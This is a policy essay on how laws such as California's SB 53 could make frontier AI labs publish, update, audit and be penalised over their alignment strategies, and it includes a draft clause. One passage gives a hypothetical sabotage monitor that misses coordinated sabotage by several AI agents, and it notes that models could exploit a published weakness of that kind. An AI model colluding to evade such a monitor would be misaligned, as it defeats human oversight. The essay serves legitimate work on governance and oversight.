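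Regulators need some information that should not be made public. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wants published frameworks to meet minimum federal standards, but it would have labs report confidentially to the government on their internal models and automated AI research. A rule on alignment strategies could similarly require labs to publish details that mainly help readers judge a method, and to report confidentially those that mainly help someone defeat it.

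Suppose a lab's monitor catches 92% of the sabotage that testers plant, but usually misses sabotage that several agents carry out together. The lab could publish the 92% figure and say that the monitor has a known weakness, but describe the weakness only to the regulator, because attackers could exploit a public description. Future models might also exploit it, since they learn from text on the internet.

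Labs will tend to redact too much if nobody checks, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check. Under Greenblatt's scheme, a lab would first publish a redaction policy limited to dangerous information and to intellectual property with little bearing on risk. Outside experts with no financial ties to the lab would then read the full text and state publicly whether the lab had followed its policy and whether it had cut key evidence. Anthropic suggests a useful standard for risk reports: someone who reads the public version should reach a similar conclusion about the risk to someone who has seen everything. A law could apply the same standard to strategies. It should also set a deadline for the review, given how long METR's small group had to work alone.

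### Updates and signatures

SB 53 requires labs to review their frameworks at least once a year, and to publish and explain material changes within 30 days, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The EU's Code also requires a yearly assessment, and a changelog for each update. Yearly reviews are slow for a field in which OpenAI published a major essay in September and a new proposal in November. Anthropic wants risk reports every six months, or more often if progress accelerates, and labs could update their alignment strategies on the same schedule.

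How labs report changes matters more than how often they report them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of safety frameworks. Developers gave some explanation for eight of the revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and a reader could have fully identified only 140 of them from the explanations. For another 134, the developer named the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it. The remaining 118 weren't mentioned.

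Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. When Google DeepMind dropped the figure from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, the latest in June 2026. If the June 2026 version is xAI's legal framework in California, an official could ask xAI where its justification for the revision is.

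SB 53 doesn't seem to have made developers better at identifying their material changes so far. They failed to identify 60% of them in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show that the law caused the difference. Zhu had Anthropic's Claude models do the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

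Zhu proposes requiring labs to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information automatically. In one small revision of Anthropic's policy, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left out or described only vaguely two of them. But Anthropic published no such copy for version 3.0, its largest revision, and its account failed to fully identify 58 of 86 changes. A marked-up copy also doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones, so a law should require the list and preferably the copy as well.

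The chief executive should sign the strategy to show that the company's leadership endorses it. In 2022 a reader asked whether OpenAI's leadership endorsed its plan, and it is still unclear whether *An Alien Mind* has such backing. Both of Anthropic's proposals would also require the company to name the officer mainly responsible for its framework. That gives people outside the lab someone to contact, but an officer in charge of compliance may have no say over how fast the lab builds its next model.

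### Whether departing from the strategy is a breach

SB 53 doesn't specify the standards or methods that a framework must contain, but it requires the company to follow whatever it writes, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained. The law therefore binds a company that makes specific commitments more tightly than one that makes vague ones. Other labs' lawyers have probably noticed that OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by telling Fortune that its framework's wording was "ambiguous".

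The alternative is to let a lab depart from its strategy as long as it publishes and explains the departure. The lab is then penalised only for failing to do so, and loses nothing by making its strategy specific. The disadvantage is that the strategy doesn't bind the lab. Mowshowitz made this complaint about Anthropic's scaling policy, which rests on trust because the company can rewrite it at any time. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes even SB 53, which does bind labs to their frameworks, as merely providing "disclosure of intent".

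For alignment, it is still better to let labs depart from their published strategies if they explain why. Nobody knows which methods will work, and a lab that finds a flaw in one should abandon it without waiting for legal advice about a fine. Legislators can put binding rules in the safety framework or in separate safety standards. But if a lab has promised to stop scaling at some level of monitorability and then continues past it, an explanation two weeks later may come too late for anyone to object. Labs should therefore announce deliberate departures in advance. They can't do that for accidents, such as OpenAI's unintended grading of its models' reasoning, so those need a short deadline that starts when the lab discovers the problem.

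### Who checks

A regulator's own staff can check whether a strategy covers every required item, but checking whether what it says is true requires access to the lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside checks on whether labs follow their frameworks were still limited, partly because no standard audits exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent auditors who read confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as auditors do in many other industries.

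Auditors could confirm that a lab ran the tests it reports and devotes as much computing power to its alignment strategy as it claims. They can't yet certify that the strategy will work on a much more capable model, and the law shouldn't require them to.

A lab that chooses and pays its own auditor will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on rigor and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones to labs at random. It also suggests a common industry fund, so that no evaluator depends on one lab for its income. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a legislature might start by requiring one audit a year, even if labs update their strategies every six months.

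### How a requirement goes wrong

The most likely failure is that labs will submit boilerplate. An official can test for it by replacing the lab's name with a competitor's and checking whether the text would still be true. Another sign is a strategy that stays the same through two updates even though the lab has released a new generation of models. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, treats how detailed a framework should be as one of the choices California has to make in carrying out SB 53. Settling this early would help, because labs will copy the first filings that are accepted.

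Labs may also make vaguer promises to avoid liability, changing "will" to "may" and dropping numbers from one version to the next. Zhu found 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds, including repeated removals of figures. Stelling and colleagues found that commitments were already so vague that readers struggled to tell whether companies had kept them. A regulator could publish a count of the numerical thresholds in each lab's strategy at every update, which would make a decline easy to see. Labs would learn to pad the count with trivial numbers, but the padding would also be visible.

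Leaks are harder to detect. A regulator should count it as a benefit if a competitor adopts an alignment method soon after a lab publishes it. Harmful leaks would help competitors build more capable models or help attackers get past a safeguard. An official could look for attacks that fit a published weakness, or for a competitor's sudden use of a technique that appeared in a filing. Neither would prove a leak, because researchers often move between labs and take ideas with them.

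The worst failure is a strategy that a lab writes for the regulator and ignores in its own work. Safety engineers were complaining by 2008 that safety cases had become "shelf-ware", and Feakins and colleagues call documents that only rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". In AI, an early sign of this problem would be a system card that never mentions the measures in the lab's strategy. An auditor could also ask a few engineers which result would make them stop a training run, and compare their answers with the published strategy.

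Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern in which labs seem not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. In the introduction to its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that these safeguards might not appear to meet its framework's standard. A regulator could require labs to put any such admission on the first page.

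### A draft clause

This clause is an attempt to put those choices into law:

> A large frontier developer shall publish an alignment strategy, signed by its chief executive, stating (a) each method it uses or has decided to use to align current and planned models, or detect misalignment in them, including internal models; (b) how it measures whether each method works, and the latest result; (c) the result it would treat as failure, and what it has decided to do if that result occurs; and (d) the staff and share of computing power it now devotes to this work. If it has nothing to state under an item, it shall say so. It shall update the strategy every six months and, within 30 days of a material change, list each change, its direction and the reason. It shall publish any departure from the strategy beforehand or, if the departure is unintended, within 15 days of discovering it.

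Separate clauses would cover redactions, audits and penalties, and define the main terms. "Planned models" should mean models the company has approved for training, so nobody has to speculate about systems ten years away. "Direction" means whether a change strengthens or weakens the strategy.

The words "has decided" exclude forecasts and opinions from the clause, which American courts are likely to protect. Items (a), (b) and (d) require facts, and (c) requires existing policy. The riskiest words are "and the reason", because the Ninth Circuit has distinguished a company's policies from its reasons for them. The legislature should make those words severable, so that a court could strike them and leave the rest.

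The clause is also most likely to change what labs do if it requires numbers. Compulsory reporting seems to have reduced companies' emissions. Labs may respond less because alignment, unlike emissions, has no standard unit, but a lab that has to publish every six months what share of its computing power goes to alignment would have to explain a fall from 10% to 4%.

A lab could satisfy (b) with an easy test, or make the failure point in (c) so lenient that no model would fail. Meta's current framework seems to allow a model to misbehave in half of its test cases. The clause wouldn't forbid that, but readers could see the number and object to it.

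### Testing the clause on two documents

Neither Anthropic's roadmap of 19 October 2026 nor *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki's essay for OpenAI, would satisfy the clause. The companies didn't write these documents with such a rule in mind, so the comparison mainly tests the clause.

| Requirement | Anthropic's roadmap | *An Alien Mind* |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's signature | No | No, the chief scientist signed it |
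| (a) Methods | Partly. It has a planned AI search of internal records and expects regular alignment audits | Mostly. It describes training methods and monitoring, but not which models each covers |
| (b) Measures and latest results | Partly. It names an automated assessment but gives no results | Partly. It reports that monitoring is getting less reliable, without figures |
| (c) Failure point and response | No | No. OpenAI will withhold scaling "as needed" |
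| (d) Staff and computing power | No | No |
| Admission of gaps | Partly. Anthropic announces that it has retired its alignment goal | Partly. Pachocki admits that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation |
| List of changes | Yes, with dates and reasons | No |

Anthropic could fix (b) fairly easily, because it already reports assessment results in its system cards. The clause should let a lab cite another public document, as long as the strategy itself includes the main figure. OpenAI has run the evaluations behind Pachocki's warning, so it could publish the results too. Item (c) would be the hardest for both companies, because it requires a decision that neither has announced.

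Anthropic's log doesn't give the date it stopped routinely running the oversight process for its training data. Under the rule on departures, Anthropic would have had to announce that decision beforehand, and outsiders could have questioned it while the company could still change its mind.

The retired goal, which Anthropic keeps in its archive, would have done better than the current roadmap on (a). It described which models the company would audit and allowed an internal model to be used temporarily before its audit was finished. It had no failure point either.

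*An Alien Mind* shows a weakness in the clause. The essay's most valuable sentence is probably Pachocki's statement that no lab is ready to continue scaling at full speed for much longer. That is an opinion, and the clause wouldn't have produced it. A company that had to publish a signed legal document might even discourage its chief scientist from writing so frankly elsewhere. The legislature could reduce this risk by protecting opinions and forecasts that a lab publishes in good faith, much as American securities law protects some corporate forecasts.

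### Testing the penalty

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to its securities filing, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

The table compares Anthropic with the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large. It estimates Anthropic's annual revenue as four times its third-quarter revenue, or $68 billion.

| Penalty | Company with $500 million a year | Anthropic |
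|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 17.5 hours of revenue | 7.8 minutes of revenue |
| $3 million, New York's maximum for a later violation | 2.2 days of revenue | 23 minutes of revenue |
| 3% of annual revenue | $15 million | About $2 billion |
| 0.01% of annual revenue per day, for 30 days | $1.5 million | $204 million |

Relative to revenue, a fixed fine is therefore 136 times heavier for the smaller company, and it would hardly deter the larger one. If an honest answer to (c) cost Anthropic just 1% of one day's revenue, about $1.8 million, the company would save money by omitting the answer and paying the fine. Revenue isn't profit, but it gives a fair idea of scale. Reputation and staff opinion would still matter, and for some labs they may matter more than any fine.

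Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have given companies 30 days to correct a violation. This grace period is fair to a lab that has misread a new law, but it would also let a lab leave out an awkward item until someone complained, then add it without penalty. The legislature could allow the grace period only once per company. Under Anthropic's tougher 2026 proposal, penalties would increase for repeated violations and with a company's global revenue.

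Omissions and lies need different fines because lies are much harder to detect. Anyone can see that an item is missing, so a daily fine only has to exceed what the lab gains by leaving it out. If only one in five lies is detected, the fine has to be more than five times what the lab gains from the lie. A fine set as a percentage of annual revenue, with no grace period, would suit a knowingly false figure for computing power or test results.

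Anthropic also lists a stronger option, in which an agency could stop a company from deploying further models until it corrects certain violations, such as failing to publish a required risk report. Labs would take this more seriously than most fines, because they could lose their lead during a delay of a few weeks. But it would be a drastic response to a minor omission, and officials could abuse it. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to prove one of a short list of violations in court. For an alignment strategy, a judge could first order the lab to publish the missing item, and block its next release only if it refused.
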